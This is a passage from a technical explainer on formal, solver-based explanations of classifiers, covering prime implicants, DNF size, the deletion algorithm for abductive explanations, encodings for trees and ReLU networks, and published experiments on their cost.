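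The Blake canonical form, which includes every prime implicant, can have more terms than there are possible inputs. Each of the $n$ features can appear in a term as it is, negated or not at all, so there are $3^n$ possible terms. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (Talebanfard, 2014), citing Chandra and Markowsky (1978), reports that the largest possible number of prime implicants is between the order of $3^n/n$ and $3^n/\sqrt{n}$. For nine features, Chandra and Markowsky's construction is a function that returns 1 if at least three features equal 1 and at least three equal 0. Fixing any three features to 1 and any other three to 0 gives a prime implicant, so the function has 1,680 prime implicants but 512 possible inputs. Of these inputs, 420 are positive, so a DNF with one AXp for each positive input needs at most 420 terms.

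Even a short DNF can have a long Blake form, since a function with a DNF of $t$ terms can have up to $2^t - 1$ prime implicants. For ten terms, the maximum is 1,023.

A policy that is easy to state can also have a very long DNF. Suppose a bank has ten categories of paperwork with three documents each, and requires at least two documents from every category. This has the same structure as an example in Talebanfard. The policy is short as an "and" of ten requirements, but a DNF is an "or" of complete reasons, so it has to list every combination of choices. Each category allows three choices of two documents, so the DNF needs $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ terms of 20 literals.

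### Linear models, forests and neural networks

Common types of model can easily compute these functions. A linear classifier computes majority by adding up the features and comparing the sum with a threshold. A random forest takes a vote among its decision trees, so nine trees that each test a different feature compute the majority of nine features. A neural network can compute the parity of $n$ features with one hidden layer of $n$ units. Unit $j$ detects whether at least $j$ features equal 1, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts these signals.

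Cooper and colleagues therefore note that linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks may need reasons whose length grows in proportion to the number of features. Among common models, only decision trees of small fixed depth are certain to have short reasons.

This is the worst case for each family, and individual members can have short DNFs. The lending rule, for example, is a linear classifier that grants a loan exactly when $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 \geq 2$. Its DNF is short because the rule has only three features and one has a large weight. A credit score that adds up 21 equally weighted features needs hundreds of thousands of terms in its DNF.

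Neural networks can match short formulas too. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained a network on each until it reached 100% accuracy. The networks had 12 inputs and six layers of 20 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Twelve yes/no inputs have only 4,096 possible combinations, so anyone can check the match on all of them.

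*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a program that learns a circuit of "and", "or" and "exclusive or" gates from examples, then builds a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function. The circuit may still have a long DNF, because a chain of "exclusive or" gates computes parity, which has no short DNF. In both cases the researchers started with a formula or circuit, so neither result measures how often a network trained on ordinary data has a short DNF.

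When the DNF is too long, another kind of exact description may still be compact. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) converts forests into circuits that sort the trees' votes. Each step takes two votes and outputs their "or" and their "and", which moves any "yes" to the front. After sorting, the output halfway down the list is true if and only if at least half of the trees voted "yes". Programs can use these circuits to find all the AXps of a decision, but a person can't read one as a lending policy.

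### Numeric features

A decision tree usually tests a numeric feature against a threshold, such as "income at least 30,000 euros". A forest has finitely many trees and so finitely many thresholds. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) collects all the thresholds for each feature and uses them to divide the feature's range into intervals. Moving a value within its interval doesn't change the result of any test, so it doesn't change any tree's vote.

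The forest thus gives the same class throughout each cell, meaning each combination of one interval per feature. So an exact DNF over the forest's thresholds always exists, and the forest can be rebuilt as a single equivalent "born-again" tree. Ten features with 20 thresholds each give $21^{10}$ cells, or about 17 trillion. A DNF doesn't have to list every cell, but it isn't guaranteed to be short.

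Threshold tests also depend on each other, which complicates the search for prime implicants. Let $m$ stand for "income at least 30,000" and $h$ for "income at least 50,000", and suppose the bank lends exactly when $h$ is true. No income makes $h$ true and $m$ false, but a program that treats this combination as a refusal will find the prime implicant $m \wedge h$, although $h$ alone is enough. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) warns that the prime implicants of a Boolean encoding may differ from those of the original classifier.

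A literal that covers several categories can shorten a formula, just as the literal "income at least 30" replaced 171 terms earlier. Ji and Darwiche describe a patient, Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type guarantee a positive decision, but the decision would be the same with type B, so a literal for "type A or B" combines two reasons into one.

Linear models and neural networks with continuous features are harder to match exactly, because their boundaries are usually slanted. Suppose a bank lends if income is greater than debt, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. On a graph, the boundary is a diagonal line. A term made of threshold tests describes a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. A rectangle on the lending side can touch the line only at one corner, so finitely many rectangles always leave gaps along it. Therefore, no finite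 DNF over thresholds on single features matches this classifier exactly. The same is true of any ReLU network whose boundary has a slanted piece.

More terms make the gaps smaller. If applicants are spread evenly over the graph, nine terms with evenly spaced thresholds can reach 95% fidelity, and 99 terms can reach 99.5%, both without approving anyone the bank would refuse.

Rounding makes an exact match possible again, but the formula is long. If the bank records income and debt in whole thousands from 0 to 200, the shortest DNF has 200 terms, one for each step of a staircase along the diagonal. If it records whole euros, the shortest DNF has 200,000 terms. Permitting the test "income is greater than debt" reduces the formula to that single test, though it compares two features rather than testing one. The length of an exact DNF therefore depends on both the classifier and the tests its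 terms may use.

### Nested DNFs and decision trees on real data

Cooper and colleagues proposed nested $k$-DNFs as a readable alternative to small trees. A nested $k$-DNF is based on a grid of literals with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each term takes zero or more literals from each row, starting from the left, and at most $k$ in total. The lending rule fits a grid with "stable income, low debt" in the first row and "guarantor" at the start of the second.

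This structure keeps the reasons for the other class short. A reason for refusal must include a failed literal from every term. If it includes two literals from the same row, every term that contains the one further right also contains the one further left, so the right-hand literal is unnecessary. A reason therefore needs at most one failed literal per row, and at most $k$ in total.

Nested DNFs and trees can express different functions. Any $k$-DNF with at most $k$ terms is nested, but some need a tree of depth $k^2$. For example, $(a \wedge b) \vee (c \wedge d)$ needs depth 4. Conversely, a tree of depth $k$ can test up to $2^k - 1$ features, while a nested $k$-DNF uses at most $k^2$ different literals.

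The researchers compared nested DNFs with decision trees on 11 public datasets, each with 11 to 68 yes/no features. They used a simple search to find the nested DNFs and the standard CART algorithm to learn the trees. They also learned a separate nested DNF for the other class. The table shows some of the results for $k = 6$, averaged over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy: tree | Accuracy: nested DNF | Accuracy: nested DNF for other class | Leaves in tree | Terms in nested DNF |
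|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 99.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 27.2 | 2.6 |
| Car evaluation | 93.6% | 83.0% | 91.8% | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| COMPAS | 67.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 51.4 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 77.4% | 79.6% | 77.0% | 43.4 | 5.8 |
| Monks-1 | 83.3% | 91.2% | 80.5% | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92.3% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 33.8 | 15.0 |

For $k = 2$, the better of the two nested DNFs was at least as accurate as the tree on 10 of the 11 datasets. For $k = 6$, each approach was more accurate on five datasets, and they tied on one. Picking the better DNF after seeing the test results favours the DNFs somewhat. The size comparison also favours them, because a tree's leaves cover both classes while a DNF's terms cover only one, but the difference in size is large on most datasets.

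A nested DNF's low accuracy doesn't prove that no short DNF exists. The tic-tac-toe data record finished boards and whether crosses won. An exact DNF for a win has eight terms, one for each line of three crosses, but no nested DNF in the experiment averaged more than about 80% accuracy. This is partly because nested DNFs must also give short reasons for the other class, and blocking all eight lines can take five squares (the centre and the middle of each side).

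The three Monks datasets come closest to testing for an exact match because their test sets contain all 432 possible combinations of feature values. On these datasets, 100% accuracy would mean an exact match with the test labels. Neither trees nor nested DNFs averaged 100% on any of the three.

### Short formulas on real data

In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) tested how well very short formulas predict real labels. They reduced each numeric attribute to whether its value is above the median. For each length limit, a solver found the formula with the fewest errors on half of the data, and the researchers stopped raising the limit when longer formulas no longer did better on the other half.

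Besides the credit formula described earlier, they obtained one of size 8 for breast tumours, with an error of 4.7%. Rewritten as a DNF, it predicts that a tumour is benign in any of three cases:

- The measure of cell-shape uniformity is not above the median.
- Neither epithelial cell size nor clump thickness is above the median.
- Neither epithelial cell size nor the measure of bare nuclei is above the median.

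The best published error the paper cites for these data was 2.6%. On radar data, its formula had an error of 14%, compared with 4% for a neural network. The paper attributes this gap to the crude split at the median.

Searching through all formulas is slow, so the group developed a faster method in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024). The method first selects at most ten features. For every combination of their values, it predicts the more common label in the data, and it then simplifies the resulting DNF. On eight of 12 datasets, the simplified formulas used fewer than four features on average. For hepatitis patients, the formulas predicted survival with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for random forests and 79.0% for XGBoost.

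This approach worked less well on harder datasets. For road accidents, a three-term formula was 73.2% accurate, about ten percentage points below the black-box models. For electricity prices, the example formula had more than a dozen terms and was still clearly less accurate than the black boxes.

The choice of thresholds also affected accuracy. In the slower experiments on seven datasets, Jaakkola and colleagues let the solver choose thresholds or intervals instead of splitting at the median. To predict which students would drop out, the solver used 2 rather than the median, 5, as the threshold for the number of second-semester course units passed, which made the formulas significantly more accurate. On several other datasets the median worked as well or slightly better, probably because the solver fitted its thresholds too closely to the training data.

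### Fitting labels and matching a model

In these experiments, short formulas often predicted labels about as well as black boxes, but, as with CORELS and COMPAS, models with similar accuracy can make different decisions. On the breast cancer data, the 2024 formulas averaged 95.9% accuracy and random forests 97.4%. If both classified the same patients, they disagreed on at least 1.5% of them and possibly as many as 6.7%.

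The uncertainty is far greater when the labels are hard to predict. The short credit formula has an error of 27% and the neural network has an error of 24%, so they could disagree on between 3% and 51% of the same applicants. The formula's fidelity to the network could therefore be as low as 49%, and only a direct comparison of their outputs would determine the actual figure.

Predicting labels and explaining a classifier exactly also call for different ways of choosing a formula. To predict labels, researchers stop lengthening the formula before it starts to reproduce accidents in the training data. But an exact explanation has to include any such accidents that the black box has learned. Jaakkola and colleagues describe adapting their method by querying the classifier on every combination of feature values, recording its outputs as labels, and allowing longer formulas until no errors remain.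 Overfitting is then no longer a concern, but they expect the exact formula to be "generally very long". For the 68 yes/no attributes in the credit data, the method could need up to $2^{68}$ queries, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$.

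## How is one abductive explanation computed when the model can be read?

Someone who can read the model can check an explanation without querying every possible input, which would be infeasible for the credit data. They can write the model as a set of constraints and give these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the constraints or proves that none exist. To test a proposed explanation, they have the solver look for an input that fits the explanation but that the model assigns to a different class. If the solver proves that there is no such input, the explanation holds across the whole feature space.

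### The deletion algorithm

The standard method starts with the complete input and tries to do without each feature in turn.

1. Let $S$ contain all the features. This is a weak AXp, because fixing every feature leaves only the input itself.
2. Take the next feature $i$. Have the solver look for an input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on every feature in $S$ except possibly $i$, and that gets another class.
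3. If there is no such input, remove $i$ from $S$, which frees it to take any value. Otherwise keep it.
4. After one pass through all the features, $S$ is an AXp.

Marques-Silva traces this algorithm to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

Suppose a bank gives applicants 4 points for a stable income, 3 for low debt, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for an existing account, and lends to anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with all four, $(1,1,1,1)$, has 10 points and gets the loan. No weight is negative, so the worst that can happen is that every free feature becomes 0. A set of features therefore guarantees the loan if its own points add up to at least 5. Testing the features in the order 1-2-3-4 gives:

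| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (income) | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | Free it |
| 2 (low debt) | 3, 4 | 3 | Keep it |
| 3 (guarantor) | 2, 4 | 4 | Keep it |
| 4 (account) | 2, 3 | 5 | Free it |

The result is $\{2,3\}$ (low debt and a guarantor). In the reverse order, the algorithm frees the account (leaving 9 points) and the guarantor (leaving 7), then keeps debt and income, which gives $\{1,2\}$.

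One pass is enough because $S$ only shrinks. The algorithm kept low debt because the guarantor and the account alone were worth too little to guarantee the decision. It later freed the account as well, so removing low debt now would leave only the guarantor, which is worth even less. In general, if a set of features doesn't guarantee the decision, none of its subsets does, so a feature that couldn't be removed earlier can't be removed later. With $m$ features, the algorithm needs $m$ solver calls.

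The order in which the algorithm tests features determines which AXp it returns. This applicant's four AXps are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. If the algorithm first tests the features outside one of these AXps, it frees all of them and returns that AXp. These four are equally long, but the order can also change the length. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$ under the earlier lending rule, testing the guarantor first leads to $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and testing it last leads to $\{x_3\}$.

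The algorithm can also start from any smaller weak AXp, such as the features on the input's path in a decision tree. It can start from a heuristic method's explanation too, if the solver first confirms that the explanation guarantees the decision, and then remove any redundant features. Each run finds only one AXp, and listing all of them requires additional methods.

### Linear models

The credit score was easy to check by hand because each feature's worst value doesn't depend on the others. This holds for every linear classifier. Let the score be $s(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, let each feature range from $l_j$ to $u_j$, and let the classifier return class 1 if the score is at least $t$. A free feature does the most damage at $l_j$ if its weight is positive and at $u_j$ if its weight is negative. The most that the score can lose through feature $j$ is therefore

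$$\delta_j = w_j v_j - \min(w_j l_j,\ w_j u_j)$$

and a set $S$ is a weak AXp for class 1 exactly when

$$s(\mathbf{v}) - \sum_{j \notin S} \delta_j \ \geq\ t.$$

Features can be freed as long as together they lower the lowest possible score by no more than the margin $s(\mathbf{v}) - t$. The applicant above has a margin of 5. Freeing income lowers that score by 4, and the remaining 1 is enough to free the account as well. For an input in the other class, the same calculation uses the highest possible score instead of the lowest.

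A smallest AXp is also easy to find. The algorithm sorts the features by $\delta_j$ and fixes them from the largest down until the worst-case score reaches the threshold. In the example, income and low debt reach 7 points, so $\{1,2\}$ is a smallest AXp. If the algorithm stops after $k$ features, no smaller AXp exists, because the $k-1$ features with the largest $\delta_j$ didn't reach the threshold and so no other $k-1$ features can. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ features.

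*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends this method to linear classifiers that abstain when the score falls between two thresholds. Explaining an abstention is harder because the fixed features must keep the score between the two thresholds, so sorting by one number no longer works. Fernandes and Rocha instead solve an integer program with one yes/no variable per feature. On 784-pixel images of the digits 3 and 8, computing a smallest explanation took an average of 23 milliseconds for a classified image and 167 for an abstention. An earlier exact method, which calls a solver once per feature, took more than a minute. Anchors, which uses sampling, took more than four minutes and gives no guarantee.

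### Turning other models into constraints

In most models the features interact, and the worst case takes a real search. If the model is a Boolean formula, a SAT solver can do this. It finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Take the refused applicant $(1,0,0)$ under the earlier lending rule. The bank grants a loan when

$$(x_1 \vee x_3) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$$

is true. Fixing $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$ makes the second bracket false, so no input with these values gets a loan. If only $x_2 = 0$ is fixed, the solver can return the counterexample $(1,0,1)$.

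For a decision list, Marques-Silva adds one variable for each rule that predicts a class other than the one being explained. This variable is true if the rule matches and no earlier rule for the class being explained does. The decision changes exactly when at least one of these variables is true. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and decision lists are rarely difficult for them in practice.

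*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, builds on two earlier encodings. The first is for random forests with majority voting, and uses a SAT formula to describe the trees and count their votes. The second is for boosted trees, which add up weights instead. This suits MaxSAT, a variant of SAT where the solver must satisfy some constraints and maximises the total weight of the others it satisfies. For each rival class, the solver finds the largest lead that class can gain over the original class while the features in $S$ stay fixed. If no rival can take the lead, $S$ is a weak AXp.

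Neural networks with ReLU units combine arithmetic with on/off choices, which mixed integer linear programming (MILP) can express. An MILP consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit that computes $y = \max(\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b,\ 0)$, the constraints are

$$\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b = y - s, \qquad y \geq 0,\ s \geq 0, \qquad z = 1 \rightarrow y \leq 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow s \leq 0.$$

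The variable $s$ is the amount by which the sum falls below zero, and $z$, which is 0 or 1, forces either $y$ or $s$ to be zero. One copy of these constraints for each unit describes the whole network.

Marques-Silva illustrates the encoding with a one-unit network, which computes $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ and returns class 1 if the unit's output is positive. At the input $(1,0)$ the output is 0.5. If $x_1$ is free, the solver can set it to 0, which lowers the sum to $-0.5$. Then $y = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, and the class changes. Freeing $x_2$ can only raise the sum, so the AXp is $\{x_1\}$. SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, accept the same constraints.

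One can compile the model into a form that makes each check quick, instead of calling a solver every time. Shih and colleagues did this by converting Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can merge. To check a set of features, one follows the matching branch at each fixed feature and both branches at each free one. If no route through the diagram tests a feature twice, the set is a weak AXp exactly when none of the routes followed leads to another class.

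A diagram for the lending rule might test the guarantor, then income, then debt. With the refused applicant's debt and missing guarantor fixed, the path splits at income, and both branches end in refusal, one immediately and the other at the debt test. Ignatiev and colleagues objected to compilation because the diagram can be exponentially larger than the model. Compilation makes most sense for a model of modest size with many decisions to explain, because the heavy computation happens only once.

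### Any AXp or a smallest one

The deletion algorithm may not return the shortest AXp. Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest one by collecting counterexamples. Each counterexample differs from the input on some features, and every valid explanation must fix at least one of those features. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a smallest set of features that includes at least one such feature for every counterexample so far, then uses the solver to check it.

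For the applicant $(1,1,1)$ under the lending rule, one possible run starts with the empty set. It fails on $(0,0,0)$, so the explanation must contain $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$. The set $\{x_1\}$ fails on $(1,0,0)$, so the explanation must contain $x_2$ or $x_3$. The set $\{x_2\}$ fails on $(0,1,0)$, so the explanation must contain $x_1$ or $x_3$. Only $x_3$ meets all three requirements by itself, and the solver finds no counterexample to $\{x_3\}$, so the guarantor alone is a smallest AXp. The number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of features.

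How hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the type of model. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The entries below describe the worst case.

| Model | Check one set of features | Find any AXp | Find a smallest AXp |
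|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Random forest or boosted trees | Hard | Hard, one check per feature | Hard |
| ReLU network | Hard | Hard, one check per feature | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^P$-hard) |

For a decision tree, a program can check a set by looking for a leaf that has another class and is compatible with the fixed values. Finding a smallest AXp is still hard because there are so many sets to choose from. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit Barceló and colleagues (2020) with the results on smallest AXps for trees and networks. For a network, there are also many sets to choose from, and testing even one is hard because *every* input matching it must get the same class. Problems with this "there is a set such that for all inputs" structure are labelled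 $\Sigma_2^P$, and most theorists believe they are harder than those in NP.

When it is easy to check whether a given set of features is an explanation, a SAT solver can help choose the set. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, prove that finding a smallest AXp then takes a polynomial number of solver calls. Their result covers decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a restricted kind of Boolean circuit that compilers often produce.

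Marques-Silva warns that "NP-hard" does not mean "impossible in practice", and experience with decision lists and forests supports this. In the 2022 survey, neural networks were among the few exceptions because the available methods did not scale to large models.

The easy entries for decision trees also depend on the strict guarantee. If an explanation only has to hold with high probability, adding a feature can lower that probability, so the one-pass argument fails. Bassan and colleagues report that finding even a subset-minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees.

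### The first experiments on neural networks

In a 2019 conference paper, Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm on very small networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They trained these on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and tried to explain every record, with a limit of 30 minutes per dataset. The MILP solver was faster on average than the best SMT solver on 10 of the 12 datasets. The table shows some of its results, averaged over the records of each dataset.

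| Dataset (features) | Any AXp: size | Any AXp: time | Smallest AXp: size | Smallest AXp: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes (16) | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
| Heart disease, "cleve" (13) | 8.6 | 0.32 s | 7.9 | 5.14 s |
| Hepatitis (19) | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
| Backache (32) | 19.3 | 0.85 s | not finished | not finished |

Across all 12 datasets, an AXp contained about 60% of the features on average. The search for smallest AXps did not finish within the time limit on three datasets. On the others, its AXps were usually only one or two features shorter than those from the deletion algorithm, so the deletion algorithm was the better choice for most purposes.

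The researchers also explained a Republican voting record that Shih and colleagues had studied. Explanations needed at least nine votes for Shih and colleagues' Bayesian network classifier, but only three to five for the four neural networks trained on the same data. Because the classifiers differ, this comparison doesn't show which method finds shorter explanations.

Images were much harder to explain. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, an AXp took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained 64% of the 784 pixels. The SMT solvers didn't explain any image within an hour, and no solver found a smallest AXp in that time.

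The order in which the algorithm tested pixels affected which ones it kept. When it worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. When it began with the pixels furthest from the centre, it kept pixels nearer the middle. All these explanations are equally correct, but a person would probably find some more sensible than others.

### A guarantee limited to nearby inputs

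Recent work on larger networks mostly weakens the guarantee. A distance-restricted AXp only has to hold for inputs in which no feature has moved by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in F.\ \Big[\max_i |x_i - v_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

Suppose the four features of the credit score can take any value from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.6$. For the applicant $(1,1,1,1)$, fixing the guarantor alone is then enough to guarantee the loan, because changes to the other features can lower the score by at most $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$ points, to 5.2. Over the whole feature space, fixing the guarantor is not enough, because the other features can all fall to 0 and leave a score of only 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every nearby input still leads to approval, so the explanation is the empty set.

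A distance-restricted AXp explains why a decision is stable under small changes to the input. It is generally not a prime implicant of the class, and a DNF built from such explanations would misclassify inputs beyond that distance unless each term also included the limits on the other features.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this restriction to free many features at once. Features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. In the original credit example, the bank still lends if either income or low debt is freed, but freeing both leaves only 3 points, too few for a loan. FAME therefore computes, for each rival class, a linear upper bound on how far that class's output can rise above the original class's output. Because the bound is linear, freeing a feature raises it by at most a fixed amount, so the budget test for linear models works for a whole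 batch of features.

Each rival class has its own budget, and finding the largest batch of features that stays within every budget is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. FAME instead builds a batch greedily, adding at each step the feature whose largest share of any one budget is smallest. It then recomputes the bounds for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of further features may change. These bounds are tighter, so it can often free another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one.

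The bounds are conservative. If a budget runs out, either a counterexample exists or the bound is too loose, and FAME keeps the feature in both cases. The resulting explanation is always sufficient within the region but may contain redundant features, which an exact solver can then remove.

The researchers compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier tool that relies on an exact solver. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and traffic signs (GTSRB) with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time, excluding images for which the whole region was already safe.

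| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were smaller on three and larger on one. The networks are tiny by current standards, and the fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten units each. Explaining a digit took more than 100 pixels, even though no pixel could change by more than 0.05.

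The largest test used ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers, on 1,024-pixel photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed about five pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU, while the full procedure freed 241. The explanations therefore kept between half and three quarters of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute this mainly to bounds that loosen as networks get deeper.

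Another approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of many small networks, each reading one feature. As in a linear model, each feature has its own worst case, and the algorithm narrows these down just far enough to rank the features by how far they can push the output towards a different prediction. The top $k$ features are then the best possible choice of $k$ features to fix, and a binary search finds the smallest $k$ that guarantees the prediction. After the ranking, the number of checks on the full network grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The result is a smallest explanation, again for a limited region around the input.

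### Intervals instead of exact values

An AXp fixes features to exact values, so it is very narrow when those features are numeric. Izza and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the AXp is "age = 65 and weight = 85", which is correct but doesn't apply to a patient aged 66.

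An inflated AXp replaces each value with a range and widens the ranges as far as the guarantee allows. If the data cover ages from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg, the inflated AXp here is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150". It covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of the feature space. Ranges can also shorten a DNF, as the literal "income at least 30" did earlier.

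There may be several ways to widen the ranges. For example, an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2 applies to the bank that lends whenever income is greater than debt, with both between 0 and 1. The rule "income above 0.3 and debt at most 0.3" guarantees the loan, and neither range can be widened without including someone the bank would refuse. This rule covers 21% of the feature space. "Income above 0.5 and debt at most 0.5" also guarantees the loan and covers 25%, the most any such rule can cover.

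Izza and colleagues define a most general explanation as an inflated AXp with the greatest coverage, and compute it for tree ensembles. The trees have finitely many thresholds, so there are finitely many regions to consider. One solver proposes the largest region around the input that it hasn't ruled out, starting with the whole feature space. A second solver searches that region for an input that the model assigns to another class. If it finds one, the first solver rules out every region containing this counterexample and proposes the next largest. The first region without a counterexample is a most general explanation.

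The method was tested on 25 inputs from each of 12 numeric datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per input. The table shows average results for random forests on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Inflated AXp: coverage | Inflated AXp: time | Most general: coverage | Most general: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders ("bupa") | 0.4% | 0.15 s | 4.2% | 13 s |
| Thyroid | 2.6% | 0.41 s | 8.9% | 2 s |
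| Banknote | 11.8% | 0.12 s | 24.1% | 21 s |
| Car evaluation | 52.4% | 0.21 s | 53.6% | 0.1 s |
| Wine | 1.5% | 0.27 s | 3.5% | 196 s |

Every run finished in time when an integer-programming solver made the proposals, but some runs on four of the datasets did not when a MaxSAT solver made them. On half of the datasets, the most general explanations covered on average at least twice as much of the feature space as ordinary inflated AXps, and used almost the same number of features. For the liver data, however, even the broadest explanation of a decision covered only about 4% of the feature space, so other rules would be needed for the rest.

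## How is a complete DNF built, simplified and checked?

The simplest way to build a whole formula is to collect AXps until they cover every decision. A program picks an applicant who gets the loan, computes one AXp with the deletion algorithm and makes it the first term. A solver then looks for an applicant who gets the loan but satisfies none of the terms so far. If it finds one, the program adds an AXp of that decision and repeats the search. Once the solver proves that no such applicant exists, the terms joined with "or" match the classifier exactly.

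For the lending rule, the program might start with the applicant $(1,1,1)$ and get the AXp $\{x_3\}$. The only approved applicant without a guarantor is $(1,1,0)$, whose AXp gives the term $x_1 \wedge x_2$. No approved applicant remains uncovered, so the program finishes after two rounds with $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$.

Every term found this way is a prime implicant, but the method doesn't minimise the number of terms. An early term can become redundant once later terms cover the same applicants.

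### Listing every AXp of a decision

An auditor may want all the reasons for a decision. The hitting-set theorem gave Ignatiev and colleagues the first algorithm for listing them. Algorithms of this kind alternate between the two types of explanation:

1. Propose a set of features that earlier findings don't rule out, and check whether it guarantees the decision.
2. If it does, shrink it to an AXp, and from then on skip every set that contains this AXp.
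3. If it doesn't, shrink the features that changed in the counterexample to a CXp. Every later proposal must contain at least one feature of this CXp.
4. Stop when no set is left to propose.

For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, a run could go as follows.

| Proposed set | Guarantees the loan? | Finding | Rule for later proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | No | CXp $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | Include $x_1$ or $x_3$ |
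| $\{x_3\}$ | Yes | AXp $\{x_3\}$ | Leave out $x_3$ |
| $\{x_1\}$ | No | CXp $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | Include $x_2$ or $x_3$ |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | Yes | AXp $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | Leave out $x_1$ or $x_2$ |

No set satisfies all four rules, so the list is complete. Each round finds one new AXp or CXp, so the search can be long even when there are few AXps. For example, if the bank has ten separate routes to a loan, with two conditions each, an applicant who meets all twenty conditions has ten AXps. That applicant loses the loan only by failing a condition in every route, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 CXps.

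*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all the CXps for a decision tree in polynomial time, without a search. For each path to a leaf of the other class, one finds the set of features on which the input differs from that path, then keeps only the minimal sets. In a tree that tests guarantor, income and debt in that order, $(1,1,1)$ differs from one refusal path on $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and from the other on $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which are the same two CXps as before.

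The AXps are then the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern MaxSAT and MILP solvers can do it in practice.

Listing all the AXps of one decision may be harder than listing the prime implicants of the whole tree. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives an algorithm that returns any requested number of prime implicants in time polynomial in that number and the size of the tree. Even listing all the AXps of a single input in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the full list would settle a long-standing open question about listing minimal hitting sets. Filtering the full list of prime implicants doesn't help, because most of them may not apply to the input.

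### Merging rows and terms

If the feature space is small enough to write out, the prime implicants can be computed directly from the truth table. Willard Quine described the method in 1952 and Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956. It relies on the identity $(A \wedge x) \vee (A \wedge \neg x) = A$, so two terms that differ only in the value of one feature can merge into a term without that feature.

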